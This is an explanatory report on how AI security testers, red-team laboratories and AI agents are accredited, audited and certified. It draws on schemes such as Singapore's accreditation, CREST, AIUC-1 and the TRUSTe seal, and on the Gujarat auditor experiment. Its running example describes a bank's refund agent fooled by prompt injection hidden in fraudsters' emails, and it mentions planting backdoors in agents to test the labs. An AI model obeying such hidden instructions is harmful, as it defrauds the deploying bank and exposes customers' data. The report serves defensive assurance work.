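Suppose ten laboratories test identical copies of the refund agent with the same 1,000 hostile emails. The accepted attack success rate is 5%, and the organiser sets σ at 1 percentage point. If the trials are independent, chance alone would produce a spread of about 0.7 points. A laboratory reporting 5.8% has a z of 0.8 and passes, but one reporting 9% has a z of 4, and its grader or simulated bank is probably faulty.

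This would show whether the laboratories can run a fixed test properly. It would be a bad way to compare laboratories that write their own attacks, because the highest success rate would be scored as an error, when the laboratory that achieved it may simply be the best attacker.

To test how well laboratories find new attacks, the organiser could instead plant weaknesses in the agent and count how many each laboratory finds. For example, it could remove the check on one type of refund, or train the agent to trust emails that mention a particular manager. NIST already has suitable material for testing one narrow skill, because it and its partners built thousands of models, with and without planted backdoors, for IARPA's TrojAI programme. But an organiser can plant only weaknesses it has thought of, and would need new ones for every round.

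Laboratories' findings can also be compared when nobody knows how many weaknesses a system has. If one laboratory finds 12 weaknesses, another finds 10, and 5 are the same, a standard method from wildlife surveys estimates the total as 12 × 10 / 5, or 24. Together the laboratories have found 17, so about seven remain. The method assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find. In practice both laboratories will find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

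No regular proficiency test for attacking AI systems seems to exist. The closest equivalent is a series of joint exercises by the international network of government AI institutes. Several members tested the same models or agents and compared their methods, aiming to improve the tests rather than grade each other.

Whether different assessors agree is still an open question. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda drawn up with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere. These participants ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies and systems seventh in importance among all the priorities, and specifications for top-level red teaming second in cost-effectiveness. The agenda calls for studies of whether assessments find real vulnerabilities, whether different assessors get consistent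 results, and whether organisations that score well have fewer security incidents.

Several of the agenda's authors would profit from more testing. Three work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded it and own shares. They disclose this, and RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, had reviewers check specifically for bias. Their admission that nobody has validated the methods is more credible because it does not help them sell tests.

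### Singapore's accreditation programme

In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit firms that test AI. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of a government agency called the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), runs the scheme. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes it as the first of its kind in Asia.

The foundation checks a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity, and whether it can do what it advertises. Applicants must also commit to doing business in Singapore. Only the technical check concerns how well a firm tests. In that check, the foundation compares the firm's services with guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit for testing applications built on language models. According to The Straits Times' *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), the kit sets out five main risks,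 the tests to run for each, and how to interpret the results.

Firms pay nothing to apply or to be accredited, and they must renew their accreditation after 12 months. A short period makes sense because attacks change quickly. EUCC certificates, by comparison, last up to five years.

The foundation planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. The public launch came slightly late, on 14 October, when AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that five firms had already gained accreditation: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. All five were among the seven firms that The Straits Times had named in May as interested. Since they were already accredited at the launch, the foundation must have started assessing firms before then, perhaps on schedule.

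IMDA's chief executive said at the launch that accreditation covers specific skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system. The bank would therefore have to check whether a firm's accreditation covers agents. In a separate guide to testing agents, published the same day, IMDA tells testers to examine what an agent does throughout a task, not just its final output. This is how a tester would notice that the refund agent had looked up another customer's address before giving a harmless reply.

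The foundation acknowledges that an accredited firm's test does not cover new risks, later changes to the system, differences between the test and real use, or risks from connecting the system to other companies' software. With the refund agent, money is lost through the connection to the payment system, so the bank would have to ask for additional tests.

The scheme may still exclude the weakest testers. Vulcan's co-founder told The Straits Times that many testers may only run public datasets or generic jailbreak prompts against a client's system. He has an interest in making competitors look bad, but the results on fixed attacks support his view that such tests are not enough.

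The foundation accredits testing firms, but it also offers to introduce them to customers and wants the local testing industry to grow. It may therefore be reluctant to reject many applicants or to remove a well-known firm from the list.

### CREST's two AI accreditations

CREST, an international industry body that accredits cybersecurity firms, launched two accreditations in 2026 that are easy to confuse. One covers the use of AI in penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. The other covers firms that test the security of AI systems. A firm with only the first accreditation may have no experience of attacking an AI agent.

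CREST opened applications for an optional accreditation in AI-enabled penetration testing on 28 July. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, reported that over 50 members had already started the process. The requirements cover how a firm governs its own use of AI, such as whether it supervises the AI and tells clients about it. *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CREST can enforce these requirements through its existing complaints and disciplinary procedures. Ten firms had obtained the accreditation by 3 September, according to *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026).

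The accreditation relevant to the refund agent is Security Testing of AI. IoT Insider reports that it sets requirements for a firm's technical expertise, test methods and governance. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* adds that the standard covers the whole system around the model, including its data sources, memory, tools and any other systems that its output affects. That scope suits an agent better than a check of the model alone. CREST members welcomed the new accreditation, and one told SecurityBrief US that it intended to apply. Their reactions show commercial interest but are not evidence that accredited firms find more weaknesses than others.

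A British government scheme goes further in checking individuals. In September 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its rules for firms that simulate attacks on high-risk organisations such as essential services. According to Mondaq's *NCSC Publishes Guidance And Scheme Documents For Cyber Adversary Simulation Scheme*, the scheme sets separate standards for the company, its methods, its reports and the people in key roles. Testers must devise their own approach to each client instead of following a script.

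The scheme is not specific to AI, but its focus on individuals would suit AI red teaming. A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results of the 2026 prompt injection competition. If a firm's best attacker leaves, its accreditation may stay valid for months while its tests get much worse. An accreditor could require firms to report such departures, or tie part of the accreditation to named people.

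### Testers in short supply

The number of British firms that offer AI security services is small but growing quickly. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), from the UK technology ministry DSIT, cites one study that found 66 providers in 2025 and another that found 111 in 2026. The corresponding figures for software security were 960 and 1,141.

These figures overstate how many firms could test the refund agent, because they include firms that offer only training, consultancy or software tools. Some of the increase may also come from firms that added "AI" to an existing service.

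The ministry's researchers surveyed 50 AI security providers between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 60% had fewer than 50 employees. Penetration testing was among the most common services, but AI security services tended to be less standardised than those for ordinary software. While 86% of the providers had heard of ETSI's standard for AI security, only 45% knew it in detail. The firms volunteered for the survey and described their own services, so actual knowledge of the standard may be lower.

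*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines why supply and demand do not match in the market for AI assurance, which includes legal and ethical checks as well as security. The Alan Turing Institute study, supported by Imperial College London, draws on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers.

Suppliers said they had trouble getting the data and details of use they needed to design a realistic test. Official guidance was often too general to test against. Short contracts gave them little reason to invest, and small companies could not always take on the risk of a defence project. They also had no recognised certificate to prove their quality.

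The lack of certificates was a problem for buyers too. Officials struggled to tell good suppliers from bad ones, and some did not know what evidence to ask for. Others assumed that anything their organisation had bought had already been tested. Slow procurement made things worse. One official said the government would get "one model a decade" if it bought AI models the way it buys tanks.

Fifteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, and secrecy makes defence an unusual market. A bank could share its requirements more easily than an intelligence agency could. But the difficulty of judging a tester's quality probably extends beyond defence. American organisations had made similar complaints about a shortage of qualified evaluators two years earlier, in comments summarised by the US telecommunications agency NTIA in *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024).

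Accreditation could help buyers, but Karner and colleagues note that accreditors may lack the knowledge to judge AI testers. If the few people who can recognise a good prompt injection all work for testing firms, an accreditor has to hire them or borrow assessors from competitors of the firm it is assessing.

### When the developer chooses the tester

Some organisations that commented to NTIA also worried that auditors would come to favour the companies that hire them. A laboratory that fails the bank's refund agent may lose next year's contract. A laboratory can be lenient without falsifying anything, for example by stopping after a week, leaving its best attacker on another project or accepting a narrow scope.

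Choosing among testers can distort the result even if all of them are scrupulously honest. Take the test in which an agent passes if no more than 3 of 300 hostile emails succeed. An agent with a true attack success rate of 2% has about a 15% chance of passing. If the bank hires k laboratories and publishes only the best result, its chance of getting at least one pass is

1 − (1 − 0.15)ᵏ.

With five laboratories, a bad agent has about a 56% chance of getting at least one clean report, even if no laboratory does anything wrong. A certifier can prevent this by requiring the bank to register every test before it starts and to disclose all the results.

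Developers of the most advanced models have even more control. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses their confidential information. Readers of a published assessment often cannot tell whether the developer softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

### The Gujarat experiment

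The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, India. The state required certain polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the environmental regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They chose 233 of them at random for a new system with four changes:

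- Plants no longer chose their auditor, because the researchers assigned one at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants, chosen at random, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot in the air), while the engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to cluster just below the limit.

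Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a limit. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters. The evidence is strong because random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups of plants differed in some other way.

The experiment tested the changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. This matters for AI because some changes would be easier to copy than others. A banking regulator could quite easily collect fees and assign laboratories, provided there are enough laboratories. Singapore had accredited five firms by October, and some of them may not test agents, so random assignment there would change little.

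Back-checks would be harder for AI agents than for chimneys. Two readings of the same chimney should be similar, so a large gap suggests cheating or a mistake. But a second red team might break the refund agent simply because it had a cleverer idea. The regulator could fairly punish a laboratory for missing an attack in a public catalogue, but not for missing a new one. Back-checkers could start by re-running the laboratory's recorded attacks on a stored copy of the agent, which would at least reveal invented or careless results.

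The Gujarat auditors also knew the right answer and hid it. There is no comparable evidence that AI testers falsify their results. If AI testers' main failing is a lack of skill, changing who pays them will help less than it did in Gujarat.

### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues apply similar ideas to companies that develop the most advanced models. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security and the models it uses internally, and to say how far readers can rely on the result. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

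| Level | How far readers could rely on the audit | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors mostly examine particular systems and rely heavily on what the company tells them | The best existing practice, recommended as a minimum for all advanced developers |
| AAL-2 | Auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
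| AAL-3 | Auditors take still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The levels would help a buyer interpret a claim that "independent experts" had examined the refund agent's model. At AAL-1, the experts might not have been able to check that the version they tested was the one the developer sells. The levels describe how much auditors can verify but don't measure their skill at attacking models.

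To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose their financial ties and would standardise the terms on which companies hire them, so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. The proposal also urgently calls for research into other ways of paying auditors. It would set up an accreditation programme to certify auditors at different levels and for different specialities.

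A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that the United States set up to oversee financial auditors after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The government would approve the non-profit's standards.

Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that already test AI or other products, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organisations could gain from a rule requiring audits, although stricter supervision would also apply to them.

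Gekker and colleagues suggest several of the same safeguards and add that auditors should not also advise the companies they audit. An auditor who had helped design the refund agent's email filter would be assessing her own work. They also propose rotating assessors and authorising governments to make spot checks, which would be the closest equivalent to the back-checks in Gujarat.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

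*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Garcia and Siegel Singh, proposes a US federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors. As in the Gujarat system, the clearinghouse would collect fees from companies into a central fund and assign auditors to them neutrally.

They argue that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by testers the companies select. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI also test models. But the concern is reasonable, because those institutes have largely depended on developers' cooperation for deeper access.

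The weakest part of the plan is that the fees are optional. A developer that expects a bad result could stay out, so the clearinghouse would mostly examine companies that were confident of passing. Customers could correct this by refusing to buy from companies outside the scheme. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this, with especially strict requirements in health and defence.

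Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a non-governmental pooled fund under independent management. Independent management would reduce the competition-law problems that can arise when rival companies pool their money. To qualify for payment, assessors would need a record of red teaming and strong security of their own.

### Audits in law and in the White House accord

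As introduced, California's 2025 bill AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. A register makes auditors easier to trace, but it is a weaker check than accreditation, which involves examining their competence.

An early version of SB 813 would have allowed the state's attorney general to approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries. This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general would have had to notice the leniency and withdraw that certifier's approval.

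The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court. If each company picks and pays its own auditor, the accord will also leave in place the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

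### Cost, secrecy and capture

Independent audits are expensive, and good ones take time. The NCSC expects a simulated attack on an organisation to take 8 to 12 weeks. If the clearinghouse had a second team repeat one test in five, the total cost of testing would rise by about a fifth. Accreditation is also a burden on testers. A specialist firm with eight employees may find the paperwork harder than a large consultancy does, even if it has better attackers. Singapore lowers this barrier by not charging fees, although firms still have to spend time on the application.

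Brundage and colleagues propose limiting the cost by reserving deep assessments for things that change slowly, such as a company's governance. Automated monitoring would cover things that change every day, and a major release or serious incident would trigger a further review. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically when its main assumptions stopped being true. If the bank replaced the refund agent's model, the finding on prompt injection would lapse, but the finding on how the bank controls access to its servers would still hold.

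Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy. An auditor with access to a model's weights and unreleased safeguards could leak them, and an auditor assigned at random might also work for a competitor. The usual solution is to let only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the board and sometimes a regulator would get the full report. Gekker and colleagues accept such protections but warn against letting developers use confidentiality to veto what auditors may examine.

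Secrecy also limits the number of available testers. Police officials told Karner and colleagues that they could not describe their needs to the whole market, so they kept returning to the same few vetted companies. Rotating assessors is difficult when only three firms have the necessary clearance.

Central assignment would free auditors from depending on one client, but the body that assigns them could also lose its independence. If it depends on fees from a few large developers, it may hesitate to accredit the auditors they fear most. If it belongs to the government, politicians may influence it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse, but also warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of US federal agencies. A partial safeguard would be to publish how often each auditor fails a system, and how often a back-check finds something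 the auditor should have caught. Outsiders could then see whether the clearinghouse keeps sending work to auditors who miss obvious attacks.

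## What do the certificates on sale prove, and do certificates improve security?

Governments have not settled how to certify AI systems for security, but companies already sell certificates and test reports for them. Most concern the AI vendor's documents, management or security controls. Testers attack the AI system in only a few schemes, and even then a buyer has to find out which version they attacked and how often they succeeded.

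It is also uncertain whether certificates make their holders more secure. The best evidence comes from outside AI and is mixed. In one study, websites with a well-known trust seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as those without it. British organisations with a basic cyber security certificate make far fewer insurance claims than others, but this may be partly because careful organisations are more likely to get the certificate.

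### Documents, management and controls

Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three AI assessments that the certification company BSI announced on 14 October 2026. One is for biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people at a distance or recognise emotions. BSI reviews the provider's technical documents and quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data. BSI is not yet a notified body, an organisation authorised to carry out the outside assessments the Act requires, so for now the service only helps customers prepare for a mandatory assessment. Its competitor DEKRA gained Dutch accreditation for the same kinds of system but has not announced that it is a notified body.

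In its risk management assessment, BSI checks how well a company identifies and controls the risks of one AI product. The criteria come from two guidance documents, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. A company that passes receives a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust. BSI also offers ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover how a whole organisation manages AI.

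BSI's performance assessment for language models is the one that a buyer of the bank's refund agent could most easily misread. BSI tests the finished application, including the customer's own data, instructions and filters, which is more informative than testing the model alone. But it measures things like whether answers are correct, relevant and free of abuse. An agent could explain the refund policy correctly to honest customers and still obey an instruction that a fraudster has hidden in an email.

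Other schemes concentrate on security controls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, bases its STAR for AI programme on a catalogue of controls. In its auditing guidelines, it tells assessors to read contracts and licences, examine the company's processes, check that safeguards are in place and look at any other certificates the company holds. It also calls for an independent assessment at least once a year, with adversarial testing "where applicable". HITRUST, an American certifier best known in health care, sells an AI security certification also based on controls. A buyer might learn from such a certificate that the refund agent has a filter on incoming email, but not how many hostile emails get past it.

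### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. Schellman, the first firm authorised to audit against the standard, describes the process in *What is AIUC-1* (2026). It usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the seller's policies and safeguards and help the seller close them. They then attack the agent to test for weaknesses such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe use of tools. Finally, an auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. BSI also offers this audit, but only for the operational controls.

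AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, uses an unauthorised refund as an example. The seller would have to show that the agent can use only approved tools, that its transactions have limits, and that the system records every use of a tool. Human approval for sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so a seller may leave it out. A tester then tries to make the agent act without authority, reach restricted data or take decisions outside its role. The test report records the acceptance criteria, the findings, any repairs and the remaining risk.

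Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, regards the certificate as useful evidence that somebody has tested controls specific to agents. But he points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent. The seller therefore decides which agent to submit, and with which tools and data. The seller also chooses its auditor.

His main concern is that AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certification gives access to. He compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies they rated. A further problem is that AIUC helps to improve an agent's defences and then judges them, while a certifier that follows ISO/IEC 17065 may not act as a consultant on a product it certifies. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that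 institutions should be free to use other methods.

### What a buyer would learn from a pass

Suppose the bank sells its refund agent to a smaller bank, which asks for a certificate. The bank could offer one under ISO/IEC 42001 or one under AIUC-1. These schemes differ more than any other two the smaller bank is likely to see, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how the seller manages AI and AIUC-1 covers a particular agent.

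| The smaller bank's question | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assessors examine? | The seller's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI | One agent, within a scope that the seller chose |
| Who vouches for the auditor? | Usually a national accreditor | AIUC |
| Did anybody attack the agent? | The certificate does not require it | Yes, AIUC did |
| Can the agent exceed its refund limit? | Unknown | The auditor checked the limits and AIUC tested the use of tools |
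| How often do hostile emails succeed? | Unknown | The buyer has to look in the test report |
| Will the agent resist attack at the smaller bank? | Unknown | Unknown if the smaller bank changes its tools, instructions or limits |

The smaller bank would learn from an ISO/IEC 42001 pass that the seller has an organised way of managing AI risks and that an auditor saw it in use. It would learn from an AIUC-1 pass that a particular agent had the required controls at the time of the audit, and that AIUC attacked the agent and accepted the results. The AIUC-1 pass is much more relevant to fraud, though it does not guarantee that attacks will fail.

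AIUC itself warns financial institutions that a provider's certificate does not show that an agent is set up properly in their environment. The smaller bank may have different payment software or allow larger refunds, so it would have to test the agent again in its own systems.

A buyer should also ask for recent test results, because a seller might have a valid certificate despite a bad result last month. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, but Zeltser notes that the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

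### Tests of models and filters

MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes a jailbreak benchmark that compares a model's responses to harmful requests with its responses to disguised versions of the same requests. The results can help a developer choose a model. The smaller bank would learn little from them about the refund agent, because the main danger there is a stranger's email and the loss depends on the agent's permissions.

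Other testers examine guardrails, products that filter a model's inputs and outputs. NSS Labs, a testing company, published a framework for these tests in March 2026 with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. According to *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026), the framework covers detecting hostile inputs, controlling data that leaves the system, and safeguards for agents. NSS Labs also claims that many companies' AI systems fail basic adversarial tests. It has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells testing, and its three supporters sell security products or AI services.

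Another laboratory, SecureIQLab, has tested AI security products under the rules of AMTSO, an association of security vendors and testers. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) lists a public test plan, with notice on 23 March, a start on 4 April and publication on 20 July. Announcing a test in advance makes it harder for a laboratory to hide unwelcome results or change the rules during the test.

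A laboratory has to test a filter and an agent together, because an unusually subtle email may fool both. If the filter stops 95% of hostile emails and the agent resists 95% of them, multiplying the two failure rates gives a success rate of 0.25% for the emails, but this is correct only if the failures are independent.

### Why a certificate might help

The main economic argument for certification is that sellers know much more about their products than buyers do. Suppose half the refund agents on the market are secure and worth €100,000 to a bank, while the other half are insecure and worth €40,000. A bank that cannot tell them apart would pay at most the average, €70,000. If a secure agent costs €80,000 to build, its developer loses money and leaves the market, so only insecure agents remain. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using the example of second-hand cars.

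A reliable certificate would let the developer of the secure agent prove its quality and charge €100,000. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of hidden quality that a certifier could reveal. Customers can judge some qualities only after many observations, such as how a system copes with rare attacks. They cannot observe others however long they use the product, such as whether the developer tested it thoroughly before release.

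Certification can also improve products, because a developer that expects credit for good security has a reason to invest in it. Cihon and colleagues cite research on ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. Certified companies were more likely to have environmental management practices, and companies with those practices had better environmental results. These are correlations, and they may exist because better-run companies were more likely to seek the certificate.

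Certification can fail in two ways. A certifier may certify a company that does not meet the requirements, or a company may meet every requirement without achieving what the requirements are for. For example, a bank could have every control on a list and still lose money to a kind of prompt injection that the list does not cover. Cihon and colleagues recommend that independent assessors repeat their assessments, collect their own evidence and ensure that failure has consequences for the applicant, without making the process so burdensome that it deters good applicants.

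### Adverse selection and the TRUSTe seal

However, certificates may attract the wrong companies, a problem economists call adverse selection. A well-known bank gains little from a trust seal, but an unknown or dubious company may gain a lot. If the certifier checks carelessly, dubious companies will get the seal and buyers will trust them more than they should.

A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if good sellers are more likely to hold it than bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a certified seller is trustworthy is

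P(t|s) = P(s|t)P(t) / [P(s|t)P(t) + P(s|not t)P(not t)],

where t means that the seller is trustworthy and s means that it has the certificate. This is higher than P(t), the buyer's estimate before seeing the certificate, exactly when P(s|t) > P(s|not t).

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested this on about half a million of the most popular websites. He obtained the list of sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of its kind. To judge how sites behaved, he used data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated programs signed up on each site's forms with a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The programs also installed each site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

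| | With the TRUSTe seal | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy sites | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy sites | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of the untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of the trustworthy ones, so the seal was a reason to trust a site slightly less. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and also among sites with sign-up forms or downloads. He checked those separately because complex sites have more ways to fail the tests.

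TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments. It rarely punished anyone and had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a site to change anything. The share of untrustworthy sites among its members rose from 0% of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. For this comparison, Edelman had to assume that the sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

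A rival seal, BBBOnLine, evaluated applicants in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites in the study were untrustworthy. This suggests that stricter checks help, but the numbers are small. If its sites had been no better than others, three or fewer would have been untrustworthy by chance about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applications, attracted few members and later stopped accepting new members.

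The study calls for some caution because Edelman was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, as he disclosed. SiteAdvisor also tested for things that TRUSTe's privacy rules did not forbid, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still deserve its seal. Edelman replies that visitors treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct. A bank could make the same mistake by treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that an AI agent resists attack.

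TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings when an early version appeared, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. This may be true and still consistent with Edelman's findings, since bad sites could have improved and remained worse than average. His data are good evidence that the seal was a poor guide for visitors, but they do not show whether getting it made a site better or worse.

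### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies basic protection against common internet attacks. It covers five areas of technical control. For the ordinary certificate, a certifier verifies the organisation's own assessment. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent testing of a sample of the organisation's systems.

In 2024 the UK's cyber security minister announced that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and the government presented this as proof that the scheme improves security. According to the NCSC, the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that accompanies the certificate. CyberSmart (2024), a company that sells certification services, cites an earlier figure of 80%, which came from comparing certified organisations with others that had the same insurance policy but no certificate.

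Comparing holders of the same policy is sensible because a policy's terms affect how often people claim, but the organisations may still differ in other ways. Just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations had a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Certificate holders were less than 1% of the total, so they may be unusual.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1% of careful organisations and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year, whether or not they are certified. If every certified organisation is careful but only a tenth of the others are, 1% of certified organisations and 9.1% of the others will make a claim. The claim rate is then 89% lower among certified organisations, and none of that difference is due to the certificate.

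The selection in this example is extreme, but there is some evidence of milder selection. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a study for the British government, surveyed 606 organisations that had or used to have a certificate and 516 that never had one. The certified organisations thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. The evaluators suggest that these organisations may already have been inclined towards security, or may have been overconfident. The certified organisations also rated their concern about attacks higher, at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the others.

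The evidence that the controls themselves work is better. The evaluation cites a 2015 study in which they mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, while none were mitigated without them. The certificate probably does some good because it leads at least some organisations to adopt these controls, but the effect is likely to be smaller than 92%. The government could measure the effect by offering free certification to randomly selected organisations and comparing their later claims with those of the rest.

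The British figures may not apply to AI. The scheme's controls are well understood and block common attacks, whoever the attacker is. Nobody has an equally dependable control against prompt injection, so a certifier of AI agents cannot get the same benefit just by checking which controls companies have installed.

### Evidence from AI

None of this evidence links an AI certificate to fewer security incidents. The 2026 research agenda by Gekker and colleagues still listed the link between assessments and incidents as something to study. AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and BSI launched its new assessments in October 2026, so neither has had long to build a record.

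The closest evidence concerns testing. HackerOne, which sells security testing, surveyed more than 300 security leaders at large companies. Williams (2026) reports in *HackerOne warns of widening AI security & testing gap* that organisations that tested at least 91% of their AI systems were 16% less likely to report an incident involving AI than those that tested a smaller share.

This is weak evidence even that testing improves security. Companies that test more may also have better staff and larger budgets. They may also notice more incidents, so the survey could understate the benefit of testing. HackerOne reported that 84% of respondents had experienced a problem, but it counted vulnerabilities as well as attacks, and finding a vulnerability can be a sign that testing is working.

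### Preparation and false confidence

Much of the benefit of an assessment may come from preparing for it. A bank preparing for AIUC-1 has to list its agent's tools, set limits on them and decide who is responsible when the agent fails. It might discover that the agent can still issue refunds through a forgotten payment system. In the British survey, 85% of the certified organisations said Cyber Essentials had improved their understanding of cyber security risks.

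Such answers are only a rough guide, because people who have spent money on a certificate may not want to admit it was useless. Sophos (2024), which sells security products, reports an even more favourable result, with 99% of companies that had improved their defences to get insurance saying the investment had brought wider security benefits. Because the question was so general, even near-unanimous agreement is weak evidence of how large those benefits were.

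A certificate can also make a company less careful. Suppose preparation for an assessment cuts the attack success rate on the refund agent from 2% to 1%, and a successful fraudster always takes the maximum refund. With a limit of €100, the bank's expected loss falls from €2 to €1 per attack. But if the certificate reassures the board enough to raise the limit to €500, the expected loss rises to €5, even though the agent is harder to fool.

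The smaller bank could be misled in a similar way if it skipped its own tests because the seller had a certificate. The risk is greatest with certificates issued without attacking the system, since a buyer can easily assume that it was attacked. Certifiers could reduce this risk by printing the scope on the certificate, including the version of the agent, the attacks used and the success rate.

### Procurement and insurance

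Companies seek certificates mainly because others ask for them. Zeltser thinks customer demand is the clearest reason to get AIUC-1. In Britain, six banks including Barclays and Lloyds joined the NCSC in promoting Cyber Essentials among suppliers. BSI, which sells validation of AI tools, cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust such tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. Their answer does not show that customers would pay more for validation.

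If procurement staff accept any certificate, suppliers have a reason to choose the cheapest and easiest one, which encourages certifiers to become lenient. Biometric Update suggests that buyers ask what the assessor examined, against which requirements, who did the work and who will recognise the result. For an agent that can spend money, the buyer should also ask for the attack success rate and the date of the last test. Both large buyers and small banks can put these questions in a contract.

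Insurers have a more direct interest in the answers because they pay for losses. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compares his standard to airbags and anti-lock brakes, which can earn a driver better terms on car insurance. An agent that passes the AIUC-1 audit could likewise be cheaper to insure. AIUC's founders also argue that their insurance business discourages them from certifying bad agents, since they would suffer from the losses.

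The strength of that argument depends on how much of the losses AIUC bears. A company that earns mostly fees and commissions, while another insurer pays the claims, would still gain by certifying more agents. The smaller bank should therefore ask who bears the loss if a certified agent is defrauded.

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes that governments require liability insurance instead of letting AI developers choose private auditors. Insurers would risk their own capital on their judgement of a developer, so they would have a good reason to pay for thorough tests. Years of claims data could also show which certificates predict fewer losses.

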